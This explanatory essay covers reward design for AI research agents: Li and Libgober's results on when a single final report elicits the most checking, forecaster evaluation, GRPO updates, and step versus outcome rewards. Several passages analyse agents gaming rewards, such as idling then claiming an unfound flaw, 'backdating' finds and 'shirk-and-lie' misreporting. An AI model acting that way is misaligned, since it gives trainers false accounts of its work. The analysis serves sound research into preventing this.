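Suppose that half of all papers are flawed and each check lowers the agent's payoff by 0.015, half as much as in the opening example. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An agent that already leans towards "sound" gains from another check only if the paper is flawed and the check finds the flaw. This has probability 0.2*μ*, where *μ* is the agent's estimate of the chance that the paper is flawed. Another check is worth making as long as 0.2*μ* is at least 0.015, which means *μ* is at least 7.5%. After eleven checks that find nothing, *μ* is 7.9%, so the agent makes a twelfth. If that also finds nothing, *μ* falls to 6.4% and the agent stops. An agent that follows this plan expects a payoff of about 0.84, against 0.50 for guessing at once, so it is better off starting to check.

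No reward scheme can get the agent to run a thirteenth check. Li and Libgober show that when the no-news belief is below one half, a reward between 0 and 1 can make one more check worth at most *μ* times the difference between two probabilities: the chance of a red flag on a flawed paper and the chance of one on a sound paper. Here that maximum is 0.2*μ*, which the plain right-or-wrong reward already achieves.

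To get more checks here, the trainer has to reduce the effort each check takes relative to the reward. Halving that effort from 0.03 to 0.015 raised the number of checks from eight to twelve. After that, each halving adds only about three more, because every check that finds nothing cuts the odds of a flaw by a fifth.

### When finding nothing is uninformative

The simplest of the three sufficient conditions is that *λ*₁ equals *λ*₀. Finding nothing then doesn't change the agent's belief, which stays at the prior until a flag appears. The agent faces the same decision in every period, so the same rule is best in every period. By Theorem 1, a V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior gets the most effort. This holds for any number of kinds of flag, whether or not the flags are conclusive.

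Suppose an agent is looking for the dataset behind a paper. It thinks the paper has an 80% chance of being sound, and each search has a 20% chance of finding the data whether or not the paper is flawed. The data would allow one test that is right 75% of the time. With the kink at 80%, that test raises the expected score by 0.10, as calculated earlier. Finding the data takes five searches on average, which together reduce the agent's net gain by 0.075, so the agent keeps searching until it finds the data or runs out of time. Under the Brier score, the test raises the expected score by only 0.028, so the agent doesn't search at all.

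Real searches may fit this condition only roughly. If researchers are slower to share the data behind flawed papers, then failing to find the data is itself a sign of a flaw, and the belief drifts.

### When any find settles the matter

Theorem 2 covers searches in which the belief drifts but every flag is conclusive. An agent working on a mathematical conjecture is a fair example, since a computer-checked proof or a counterexample settles the question. If counterexamples tend to turn up sooner than proofs, a long search that finds neither makes the conjecture look more likely to be true. The flaw hunt also fits, because its checks never report a flaw that isn't there.

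The closest earlier result is in Gerardi and Maestri's *A Principal-Agent Model of Sequential Testing* (2011). Their agent also searches in secret, but only for conclusive evidence of one of the two answers, whereas Li and Libgober allow evidence for both. Under the best scheme in Gerardi and Maestri's model, the agent earns a reward only when its messages match the truth.

The best rule is again a bet. A correct answer earns the full reward of 1 if it is the answer towards which the no-news belief drifts. In the flaw hunt, that answer is "sound". An agent that works to the end answers "sound" on every sound paper, because it has either confirmed that the paper is sound or found nothing. It therefore collects any increase in the reward for a correct "sound" on all of these papers. An idle agent collects the increase at most that often, so raising this reward to 1 never weakens the incentive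 to work.

The reward for a correct "flaw" is harder to set. Suppose 90% of papers are flawed, because the agent works on papers already marked as suspicious. If both correct answers earn a reward of 1, an agent that claims a flaw without checking has an expected reward of 0.90. An agent that plans up to 22 checks is right on more than 99% of papers, but the checks reduce its reward by 0.10 on average, to about 0.893, so it would do better not to check at all.

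Cutting the reward for a correct "flaw" makes an unsupported claim less attractive.

| Share of papers flawed | Reward for a correct "flaw" | Checks the agent will make | Expected payoff from searching | Expected payoff from claiming a flaw at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 15 | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 17 | 0.3604 | 0.3600 |

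In the second row, the payoff from searching is what the agent would get from its best plan if it did search.

The lower reward has a drawback, because each find is now worth less and the agent gives up sooner. At a reward of 0.3 it stops once the chance of a flaw falls below 25%, instead of 7.5%. The trainer therefore wants the highest reward at which the agent still starts and doesn't just claim a flaw. Seventeen checks is the most that any scheme can get here, unless it uses randomness. (The margins in the last two rows are so thin that noise in training could easily swamp them. That is a problem with learning, and the theorem assumes an agent that knows its payoffs exactly.)

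This problem arises only for a limited range of priors. With checks at 0.015, a reward of 1 for either correct answer gets the most effort up to a prior of about 89%. Between about 89% and 92.5%, the reward for "flaw" has to be lower, and above 92.5% no scheme gets the agent to run even one check. With checks at 0.03, the reward for "flaw" has to be lower over a wider range, from about 76% to 85%.

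A trainer can motivate the agent to keep searching while its belief that there is a flaw falls from 90% to 49%, or from 49% to 6%, but not the whole way. With the reward kept at 0.4, the agent's belief falls from 90% to 49% after ten fruitless checks. An agent that started at 49% with a reward of 1 would make twelve checks. But if the trainer promised to raise the reward from 0.4 to 1 after ten periods, an agent that started at 90% would idle for those ten periods and then claim a flaw, for an expected reward of 0.90.

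Letting the reward for reporting a flaw fall over time doesn't help either, because a single scored report with a constant reward gives at least as strong an incentive to work at every point. The constant reward is set to the falling reward's value at the last moment when an agent that had stopped working would still rather claim a flaw than answer "sound". Before that moment, the constant reward is lower than the original. An idle agent that claims a flaw loses the difference on every flawed paper, while a working agent loses at most that much. After that moment, the constant reward is higher, which benefits only agents that really find a flaw, since an idle agent would answer "sound" anyway.

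A rising reward can be right in other settings. In one version of the model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the agent has one approach that everyone knows to be valid, and both sides grow more pessimistic about the problem's difficulty as work goes on. The best contract then raises the agent's share over time to keep it working. This probably works because the agent must solve the problem to earn the reward, whereas an agent hunting for flaws can claim one it never found and will usually be right when 90% of papers are flawed.

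### When finds can point only one way

Theorem 3 doesn't require a flag to be conclusive, but it allows only one kind of flag. Finding one moves the belief one way, and finding nothing moves it the other way. Checking a paper's tables for statistical oddities roughly fits this case. An oddity suggests a flaw, though honest papers contain some too, and no single check clears a paper.

One final report is still enough, but a simple bet may not be, because the trainer may have to give the agent some reward even when its answer is wrong. This is surprising, since rewarding wrong answers leaves less room under the limit of 1 to reward right ones.

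Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of papers are flawed and each check lowers the agent's net reward by 0.02. Until an oddity appears, each check finds one with probability 0.6 in a flawed paper and 0.3 in a sound one. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct "sound" and 0.75 for a correct "flawed". An agent that claims "flawed" at once expects a net reward of 0.600, and one that plans up to four checks expects 0.597, so the agent doesn't check at all. If the trainer cuts the reward for "flawed" to 0.65, the agent does check, but stops after three checks at most. In this example, no pair of rewards for the two claims gets the agent to plan up to four checks.

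Now the trainer keeps the original bets and adds a third option, which earns 0.70 if the paper is flawed and 0.20 if it is sound. The agent only reports a probability, and the program applies the third option if that probability is between 53% and 80%. An agent that plans four checks expects to earn 0.601, compared with 0.600 for stopping at once, so it starts checking and makes all four checks.

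The third option works because an oddity found late is less convincing than one found early. An oddity in the first check raises the agent's belief in "flawed" from 80% to 89%. If the first three checks find nothing, the belief falls to 43%, and an oddity in the fourth raises it only to 60%. At 60%, the third option has an expected reward of 0.50, compared with 0.45 for betting on "flawed" and 0.40 for betting on "sound". The agent takes this into account when it decides whether to start checking. An agent that runs no checks gains nothing from the third option, because at 80% it is worth exactly as much as a bet on "flawed".

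The option does make quitting partway through more attractive. After two blanks, it shrinks the advantage of continuing over quitting from about 0.105 to 0.076. But the agent had more motivation than it needed at that point, and little to spare at the start. Li and Libgober call the guaranteed part, here 0.20, a base reward. They contrast this with Szalay's 2005 model, in which an agent learns all at once and the best contracts offer only extreme options. When beliefs change during the search, an option that is intermediate early can be extreme later.

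In the general proof, Li and Libgober consider the reward an agent would expect if it stopped after each fruitless check. They show that some scheme with the most effort makes this expected reward a convex function of the no-news belief. As before, each straight line that touches the curve from below is one option in a scoring rule, but some of these lines may require rewards outside 0 to 1. If so, Li and Libgober flatten the curve over the beliefs the agent holds early on. This reduces the payoff from stopping by at least as much as it reduces the payoff from working, so the agent still has reason to continue.

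### What the theorems assume about rewards and costs

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If all three fail by a large enough margin, so that the belief drifts and inconclusive flags can point either way, interim reports can get more effort than any final report can.

The results still hold under some changes that matter for research agents. Each check can take more work as the agent does more of them, as may happen when an agent has to process an ever longer record of its own work. The chance of a find can also change during the search, for instance because the agent tries the most promising places first. Theorem 3 then also requires that the belief after a find move in only one direction as the search gets longer. The results also hold for an agent that cares less about later payoffs, since discounting has the same effect in the model as a change over time in the work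 each check takes.

Random messages from the trainer are an exception, because the theorems compare only schemes without them. If the trainer announces partway through that the reward for a correct "flaw" has gone up, and the agent could not have predicted this, the agent may work for longer than under any fixed scheme. The trainer has to make such announcements rare and sometimes cut the reward instead, so that the agent doesn't idle while hoping for an increase. Some searches then run longer and others shorter, which Li and Libgober suggest could suit someone who cares only about very confident conclusions.

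The limits on the reward matter even more. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a risk-neutral agent that acquires information in secret and find that sufficiently large penalties let the principal do as well as if it could watch the agent work. In the flaw hunt, a small penalty is enough. Suppose 90% of papers are flawed, either correct answer earns 1, and the trainer subtracts 0.1 for wrongly claiming a flaw. The penalty never applies to an agent that claims a flaw only after finding one, but it lowers the value of an unsupported claim to 0.89, slightly less than the 0.893 from searching. The agent then makes 22 checks, compared with at most 17 when rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

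Someone who trains a model can usually choose negative rewards, so using them may be a more practical remedy than cutting the reward for correct answers. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 fits an employer who can only offer a fixed prize, such as an endorsement, which is how Li and Libgober interpret their reward.

### One prediction to test for skill

A single well-chosen report can also be enough when the aim is to find out how good a forecaster is. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a politician who wants to hire an election forecaster. The forecaster receives a new signal each period without doing any work, and a good forecaster's signals are more accurate than a bad one's. Both types want the job. The politician decides whether to hire after seeing the forecaster's reports and the election result.

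If the politician could see the signals, it would help to check their consistency as well as their accuracy, because a good forecaster's signals agree with each other more often. But a forecaster who wants the job can fake consistency by repeating the same report. Given this, the best rule without randomness is to ask for a prediction on one chosen date, ignore reports at all other times, and hire the forecaster if the prediction comes true. The politician doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance.

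The date on which the politician asks for a prediction affects how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and a bad forecaster's 60%, and the election result reveals the truth. After one signal, the good forecaster is 20 percentage points more likely to predict correctly. The gap grows to 26 points after five signals (94.2% against 68.3%) but falls to 24.7 after nine, and with enough signals both forecasters are almost certain to be right. The politician should therefore ask after five signals and ignore whatever the forecasters learn later. Deb and colleagues compare this to setting a time limit for an exam with one hard true-or-false question, where everyone guesses if the limit is too short and everyone gets it right if the limit is too long.

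Li and Libgober collect the final report after the work is done because they want the agent to learn as much as possible. A tester who wants to compare agents may have to cut the search short. The two results also rest on different assumptions, since the forecasters in the hiring problem never choose whether to make an effort.

Deb and colleagues show that the case for a single prediction holds for any number of skill levels and almost any pattern of signals, provided the event has only two outcomes. But if the politician can hire with some probability instead of always or never, offering a choice can sometimes work better. In an example with three periods, a forecaster can predict early and get the job for certain if right, or wait one more period and get it with a lower probability if right. Forecasters whose first two signals agree will predict early, and good forecasters' signals agree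 more often.

A third possible outcome can also make an earlier report useful, even without randomness. In another of their examples, a good forecaster's signals show which outcomes will not happen, while a bad forecaster's signals give only weak evidence of which one will. The best scheme makes the forecaster rule out one outcome after the first signal and choose between the other two after the third. This doesn't hurt a good forecaster, but a bad one may have already ruled out the outcome that its later signals favour.

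## When do interim reports get more effort than a final report alone?

When there are only two possible answers, a single final report gets the most effort if finding nothing is uninformative, if every flag is conclusive, or if there is only one kind of flag. Many investigations meet none of these conditions. An agent that reads a paper's code and data might find a red flag, such as an unexplained exclusion, or a green flag, such as a robustness check that holds up. Neither flag is conclusive about whether the paper is flawed, and a long search that finds neither shifts the agent's belief a little. Li and Libgober's *Implementing Evidence Acquisition*, an earlier version of the same paper, identifies this combination as the case where a single final report can fail to get the most effort.

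### What Theorem 4 says

Theorem 4 (Theorem 5 in the latest version, which renumbers them) covers papers that are less than 50% likely to be flawed, and searches in which finding nothing makes a flaw look less likely still. The agent therefore grows surer of the answer it already favoured. Every scheme with a single report then gets strictly fewer checks than the best scheme with interim reports, provided that:

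- The chance of a red flag is sufficiently higher on a flawed paper than on a sound one. The difference, multiplied by the prior, must exceed the effort each check takes. Otherwise the agent may not work under any scheme.
- Both kinds of flag turn up at some minimum rate on both kinds of paper, so no flag is close to conclusive.
- Flawed papers produce flags only slightly more often in total than sound ones, so the no-news belief drifts slowly.
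- The deadline is late enough that the agent stops because of its incentives and not because it runs out of time.

The theorem guarantees that some rate of drift is slow enough, but doesn't give a general figure for that rate. If the drift is exactly zero, one report is enough again.

The search also has to last more than two periods. Li and Libgober prove that with two periods, one report suffices whatever the evidence is like. The trainer can keep all the first period's options available in the second without making it more attractive to idle then, because an agent that planned to idle could already have chosen one of those options in the first.

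### Why one bet cannot do both jobs

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of papers are flawed and each check lowers the agent's payoff by 0.07. If a paper is flawed, each check has a 30% chance of finding a red flag and an 11% chance of finding a green flag, until a flag appears. If the paper is sound, those chances are 10% and 30%. Each check that finds nothing lowers the odds of a flaw by 1.7%, so the agent's estimate of the chance that the paper is flawed falls from 40% to 39.6% after one such check and 35.3% after twelve. By the ceiling described earlier, no scheme with fixed rewards between 0 and 1 can get the agent to do more than 13 checks.

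The trainer gives a reward of 1 for correctly claiming "flawed" and has to choose the reward for correctly claiming "sound". An agent that claims "flawed" without checking has an expected reward of 0.400.

| Reward for a correct "sound" | Longest search the bet can sustain | Expected payoff from planning that search | Checks the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 7 | 0.420 | 7 |
| 0.63 | 9 | 0.403 | 9 |
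| 0.618 | 10 | 0.398 | 0 |
| 0.545 | 13 | 0.365 | 0 |

The first row is the V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior, which gives the strongest incentive to start. After seven checks, though, the agent believes the paper is probably sound, and it won't risk the 0.667 it gets for saying so by checking further. Another check could raise a red flag, which would usually make it switch to "flawed", and some red flags are false alarms.

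The last row has its kink at 35.3%, the belief after twelve fruitless checks. An agent that had somehow reached that point would make a thirteenth check. But at 40%, it does better to claim a flaw at once, because a correct "sound" earns only 0.545 and so finding a green flag gains it too little.

A final report with more than two options doesn't help in this example. Any scoring rule with rewards between 0 and 1 is a blend of bets like these, plus fixed rewards that don't affect effort. No blend gets the agent both to start and to make a tenth check, so a single report can get at most nine checks.

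### What the interim reports do

Now the trainer lets the agent report at any time, but the reward for a correct "sound" report falls in small steps as the agent makes more checks, from 0.668 after the first check to 0.625 after the fourth, 0.586 after the eighth and 0.574 after the eleventh or twelfth. A correct "flawed" report always earns 1. The agent makes twelve checks under this scheme. At the start, it expects a payoff of 0.411 from this plan, compared with 0.400 from claiming a flaw at once.

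The trainer doesn't verify any of the reports, but each one commits the agent to a reward option. If the agent finds a green flag in its second check, it should report this immediately, because the reward for "sound" only gets worse with time. If it finds nothing for ten checks, it can no longer get the early reward.

Most flags turn up early, so when the agent decides whether to start, it expects to earn the early rewards. The later, lower rewards apply only if it has searched for some time without finding anything. By then a lower reward for "sound" is useful because it makes stopping less attractive.

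With only a final report, the trainer couldn't tell these two situations apart. If the options included a reward of 0.668 for a green flag found in the first check, an agent that had found nothing would claim at the end that it had found one in that check. Li and Libgober call this backdating. In the example, backdating would turn the whole schedule into a constant reward of 0.668, and the agent would stop after seven checks.

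A schedule that rises over time fails for a similar reason. Suppose the reward for "sound" rose from 0.574 to 0.668 during the search. An agent with an early green flag would wait until the reward peaked to report it, and an agent that had stopped working would also wait until then to report. The later reward is in effect available from the start, because the agent only has to wait for it. Li and Libgober call the resulting behaviour "shirk-and-lie", in which the agent stops working and later claims the find that earns the most.

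This happens because the agent's findings are hidden from the trainer. In many economic models of experimentation, both sides can see a success when it happens, so the employer can safely offer more for late successes to keep a discouraged worker going. A trainer could do the same if a program could confirm each find, for instance by rerunning the analysis that produced the flag, and if the agent could not delay an early find and present it as a late one.

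### The best schedule

Theorem 5 (Theorem 1 in the latest version) describes what a schedule that gets the most effort can look like, for any prior and any rates of evidence. An agent that reports a green flag gets the same option as one that gives up after finding nothing. At first, this option may give a reward of 1 if the paper is sound and a smaller reward if it is flawed. The trainer lowers the smaller reward first, and lowers the reward for "sound" only after the smaller one has reached zero. Either reward can also stay constant, as happens when a single report is enough.

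This path determines the option for a red flag, which gives an agent with that flag as much reward as possible without tempting an agent that has found nothing so far to stop and claim one. An agent is surer of a flaw after an early red flag than after a late one, so the best option may change over time. The reward for a red flag on a paper that turns out to be sound can rise, as long as the reward on a flawed paper falls enough to compensate.

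There is usually no simple formula for how fast the rewards should fall, but a trainer who knows the prior and the rates can compute the best schedule with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For each possible length of search, the program finds the most effort per check that the agent would tolerate. The trainer then picks the longest search for which that maximum is at least the actual effort per check.

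To prove Theorem 4, Li and Libgober use a cruder schedule that keeps the kink of the bet at the agent's current no-news belief, *μ*ₜ. A correct "flawed" earns 1, and a correct "sound" earns

*μ*ₜ / (1 − *μ*ₜ)

At a belief of 40% this gives 0.667, and at 35.3% it gives 0.545. The agent always faces the bet that would best motivate a single further check. But each check now also lowers the reward for "sound", which gives the agent a reason to report early. When the belief drifts very slowly, this loss is negligible and the schedule gets close to the maximum. A schedule that falls too quickly can be worse than a constant bet. In the example above, the belief drifts too fast, and the agent makes only six checks, compared with nine under the best constant bet.

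### A search of ten periods

Li and Libgober also computed the best schemes for a search of ten periods in which the prior probability of a flaw is 2/3. On flawed papers, a check finds a red flag with probability 1/3 and a green flag with probability 1/10. On sound papers, it finds a red flag with probability 1/10 and a green flag with probability 1/5. The prior is above one half, so Theorem 4 doesn't apply, but the same kind of conflict arises. If the checks find no flags, the belief that the paper is flawed falls quickly, from 67% to 51% after three checks and 23% after nine.

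With interim reports, the agent will work to the end as long as each period of effort lowers its payoff by no more than about 0.049. That limit is roughly a fifth higher than the limit of about 0.041 with a single final report. The search has only ten periods, so the exact figures depend on details such as when each option closes and shouldn't be taken too literally.

With interim reports, the option for a green flag starts out favorable to the agent and gets worse over time, as Theorem 5 describes. When there is only a single report, however, an agent whose green flag came late gets a higher reward for "sound" than one whose flag came early. The agent with the late flag is surer that the paper is sound, so it picks an option that gives a higher reward if it is right. All the options are open at the end, and the trainer hasn't raised any rewards during the search.

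If each check lowers the payoff by 0.045, which is between the two limits, the agent runs only three checks under a V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior. It runs five under the best simple bet, which gives 1 for a correct "sound" and 0.7 for a correct "flawed".

### How much are the extra checks worth?

All these results count the checks an agent would make if it kept finding nothing. Most searches end much earlier because the agent finds a flag. In the ten-period case, only 9.5% of searches get through five checks without a flag. Making up to ten checks instead of five would raise the agent's share of correct answers from about 72.4% to 73.6%.

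In the example where 40% of papers are flawed, the benefit is even smaller. Fewer than 1% of searches go nine checks without a flag, so the three additional checks raise the share of correct answers by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This is a limitation of Theorem 4, because the theorem requires the belief to drift slowly while flags keep arriving at a reasonable rate. If green flags turned up on 10.1% of flawed papers in that example instead of 11%, the belief would drift ten times more slowly, and a single report could get more than 90 checks. Interim reports could do better only in searches that had gone that many checks without a flag, which happens in fewer than one search in a billion billion.

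For training on ordinary questions, the theorem gives a weak reason to add interim reports, and the choice of bet matters much more. In the 40% example, if the trainer chooses 0.618 instead of 0.63 for a correct "sound", the agent runs no checks instead of nine. A trainer may still care about rare, long searches, for example if a missed flaw would be very serious.

### What the result depends on

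**Limits on the reward.** The conflict arises because the reward cannot go above 1 or below 0. Small changes to these limits can remove the advantage of interim reports. In the 40% example, if the trainer subtracts 0.06 when the agent calls a flawed paper sound and gives 0.65 for a correct "sound", a single report gets 13 checks, one more than the declining schedule got with rewards between 0 and 1. If the trainer instead lowered the search penalty from 0.07 to 0.0675 per check, a single report would get 12 checks, the same as the schedule.

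Someone training a model can usually do either, and both are simpler than a schedule of rewards.

To set the schedule correctly, the trainer has to know the agent's initial estimate that a paper has a flaw and how quickly that estimate falls. If the agent reads the abstract and raises its estimate from 40% to 45%, it will claim a flaw at once under the schedule above. The constant bet of 0.63 has the same weakness, but the schedule has more numbers to get right. The schedule also leaves little room for error, because after six fruitless checks the agent prefers to continue by less than 0.0001, a difference unlikely to affect a model's training.

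In the model, the first flag ends the search, so the agent needs to choose a payment option only once. A real investigation often turns up several pieces of evidence, and the first may be a reason to look harder. If the agent had to commit to an answer at its first green flag, it would have no reason to look for the red flag that might follow. A trainer could let the agent revise its report, but Li and Libgober's theorems don't cover that case.

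### Rewards that change at random

The theorems also rule out random messages from the trainer. As explained in the previous section, an agent that expects a higher reward later will do no work at first and then claim to have found something.

A random change in the reward avoids this problem because the agent has to start work before it knows which reward it will face. Li and Libgober construct such a scheme for searches where the only possible flag is a conclusive red one. The trainer starts with a slightly lower reward for a correct "flawed" than the best fixed scheme would offer. Halfway through the planned search, the trainer announces whether the reward has changed. It falls to zero with a small probability, rises with a much smaller probability, and otherwise stays the same. The chance of a rise is the square of the chance of a fall, so a 1% chance of a fall goes with a 0.01% chance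 of a rise. If the reward rises, the agent searches longer than it would under any fixed scheme.

The trainer can't count on this extra effort every time, but an occasional very long search can still be useful. Suppose a journal would withdraw its warning about a paper only if the probability of a flaw fell below a level that no fixed scheme could reach. A search that found nothing would then change the journal's decision only under the random scheme, and only occasionally.

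The trainer must also be able to commit to the probabilities. This is easier in training than in an employment contract, because a program can draw the random number. However, a 0.01% event would occur about once in 10,000 rollouts, so the model would have very little experience of it to learn from.

### Interim reports are not graded steps

Process rewards in machine learning usually depend on a person or a program judging the work. In Li and Libgober's model, nobody judges the interim report when the agent makes it, so an agent that reports "green flag, second check" gets the same reward whether or not the flag was real.

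The agent reports honestly because the trainer chooses the reward options so that none is better for the agent than the one meant for its situation. This argument depends on the agent understanding the options, and it doesn't establish whether trained models fabricate reports in practice.

The reports also affect effort only through the agent's expectations. A declining reward for "sound" gives the agent a reason to continue because of what it expects to gain or lose later, but it doesn't give the training algorithm any information about which searches were useful. An agent that searches well but gives the wrong answer can still earn nothing under the best schedule, just as it can under an outcome reward.

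## Does a reward at the end teach a model which steps mattered?

Li and Libgober's agent knows how its reward works and decides after each check whether another is worthwhile. A language model in training doesn't make this kind of decision, because training just makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes a related difference in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Most economic models take the agent's goals as fixed, whereas reinforcement learning can change an AI's goals in response to what it did earlier.

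The economic results still describe where training would end up if it worked perfectly. If no reward between 0 and 1 can make a thirteenth check worthwhile, a model that maximises its average reward won't make one, however it was trained. But training can stop well short of that point if the model never tries a good strategy or the updates don't reinforce it. The theorems also assume an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, and Hadfield and Koh point out that there is little research on whether language models have stable beliefs.

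### Where a model's effort costs come from

The pressure on a model to limit its effort comes mostly from the trainer's penalties and caps. A penalty applies to every search or token, whereas a cap on turns or response length has no effect until the model reaches it, and then prevents any further steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with a cap on response length but no penalty for long responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and the response followed a set format, so long reasoning earned nothing by itself. Even so, the responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in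 training, DeepSeek doubled the cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the old cap had been limiting the model's performance.

The finished model, R1, also adjusts its effort to the problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems from 2024 and more than 18,000 on the hardest. An outcome reward should produce this pattern, because it encourages work only to the extent that the work makes a right answer more likely. By the same logic, a search agent that can already answer from memory gains no reward by searching.

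A model can also fail to adopt a strategy because it is hard to learn. DeepSeek first tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved much on AIME. As their responses grew longer, they tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra reasoning.

A strategy that the model rarely tries is also hard to learn. An agent might download a paper's data in one rollout out of 200 and reach the right answer in 30% of those rollouts. With eight rollouts per question, just over 1% of questions would have a successful rollout that included the download. Training would seldom have such a success to reinforce, even though the reward doesn't discourage the download.

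### How GRPO turns scores into updates

DeepSeek trained its models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that Turtel and colleagues modified for their forecasting model. If rollout *i* in a question's group earns a reward of *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes everything in the rollout more likely or less likely. A larger advantage, positive or negative, changes these probabilities more, although the algorithm limits how far a single update can go.

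Each rollout with the rarer result gets a stronger update. If one rollout out of eight is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer then has an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong answer has −0.38. With seven right answers and one wrong one, the advantages are +0.38 for each right answer and −2.65 for the wrong one.

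The model learns nothing from a question when all the rollouts get the same reward. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, this happens in a group of *G* rollouts with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

| Success rate on the question | Ties with 8 rollouts | Ties with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
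| 90% | 43% | 19% |

Ties are therefore most common on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where better investigation might help most. Larger groups reduce the problem but take more computation. Lin and colleagues describe another algorithm, DAPO, which replaces questions on which all rollouts succeed or all fail with newly sampled ones. This fills each batch with useful comparisons, but the model still learns nothing from the questions it always gets wrong.

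A search penalty can make tied groups harmful. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, four of them made two searches and four made six, and each search reduces the reward by 0.001. The rewards are then −0.002 and −0.006. GRPO divides by the spread, which is also tiny, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the first four rollouts had been right and the other four wrong. A penalty of 0.001 would hardly affect a rational agent, but under GRPO it could determine the entire update for two thirds of the groups on a question with a 5% success rate, and each of those updates would teach the model to search less. The trainer can avoid this by not dividing by the spread, as Turtel and colleagues did, or by discarding groups in which every answer is wrong.

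### Lucky guesses and wasted steps

An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful investigation that reaches the same answer. Suppose one rollout investigates a paper and is right 90% of the time, while another flips a coin. The investigation scores higher in 45% of such pairs, the two tie in 50%, and the coin flip scores higher in 5%. In that last 5%, the update makes guessing more likely and investigating less likely. Training still favours investigating by a wide margin overall. But if investigating is right only 60% of the time, it scores higher in 30% of pairs and lower in 20%, so the model needs many more comparisons to learn that investigating is better.

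Wasted steps within a rollout average out in a similar way. If an agent repeats a query in half of its rollouts and doing so doesn't affect the answer, the repetition will appear about as often in successes as in failures. Training encourages it after successes and discourages it after failures, and these updates roughly cancel in the long run, although chance may reinforce the habit for a while.

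A reward at the end can teach a model which steps mattered if training covers enough varied rollouts. It is harder to determine how many rollouts this takes compared with rewarding each step.

### How much the total reveals about the steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two versions of the same fixed collection of rollouts, one with a reward for every step and one with only the total. The paper estimates the missing step rewards by choosing the candidate reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then train on the estimates.

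This might seem unlikely to work, because errors can cancel. If the estimate for one step is 0.3 too high and the estimate for the next is 0.3 too low, the total is still right. But it can work when different rollouts pass through the same situation. Imagine that an agent gets a paper's data either from a public repository or from the authors, and then either reruns the full analysis or checks a single table. The totals are:

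| | Reruns the analysis | Checks one table |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the repository | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Data from the authors | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Using the repository is worth 0.2 more than asking the authors, whatever the agent does next. Rerunning the analysis is worth 0.5 more than checking one table, wherever the data came from. If the errors in the estimates canceled in one of the four combinations, the estimates would give the wrong total in another.

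Jia and colleagues prove that when the estimated rewards are used to predict how well a strategy will do, the error is, up to a constant, at most

√(*H*³ × *C* × log(*N*/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of rollouts, *N* is the number of candidate reward functions, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes a given action in a given situation and how often that happened in the data. For the same coverage, doubling the number of steps may require eight times as many rollouts.

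That is a lot of data, but researchers had feared needing far more. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every route passes through the same situations, and the agent that produced the data took the right action half of the time at each step. It would have completed the full correct sequence only once in about a million rollouts. The guarantee requires only that each right action be common in its own situation, so *C* is 2 rather than a million. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards work much better in practice, the likely reason is weak algorithms rather than a lack of information in the totals. GRPO is a plausible example, since it gives every step the same credit without estimating which steps deserved it.

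Jia and colleagues' assumptions fit language models only partly. They assume that the true step rewards are among the candidates and that the rollouts exist before training starts. GRPO keeps producing new rollouts during training, a case they leave for future work. More seriously, a language model's situation includes all the text so far, so two rollouts hardly ever pass through the same one. Good coverage then means covering entire rollouts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss a related training method, and this brings back the factor of a million. In the worst case, data with step rewards needs the same coverage, so outcome data may be no worse, but both guarantees become too weak to be much use in practice.

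The theorem also requires the total reward to be the sum of the step rewards, which rules out some process rewards. For example, a person may mark down a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer. That mark reflects a standard that scoring the final answer doesn't measure, so no number of right-or-wrong scores can fully replace it.

### Adding step rewards without changing the best strategy

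In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add step rewards that leaves the best strategy unchanged. The trainer assigns each situation a number, called its potential. Each step then earns a bonus on top of the usual reward. Without discounting, the bonus is

bonus = potential after the step − potential before it

In potential-based reward shaping, the bonuses over a whole rollout add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If every finished rollout has a potential of zero, all rollouts on a question receive the same total bonus, so the bonuses can't make one strategy better than another.

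For example, the trainer could set the potential at 0.1 for each key passage the agent has found. An agent that finds three passages earns 0.1 each time and loses 0.3 when it submits its answer. Without the deduction, the agent would keep 0.3 for retrieving the passages even if it ignored them. A flat bonus for each search would be worse, because the agent could keep collecting it by repeating the same query.

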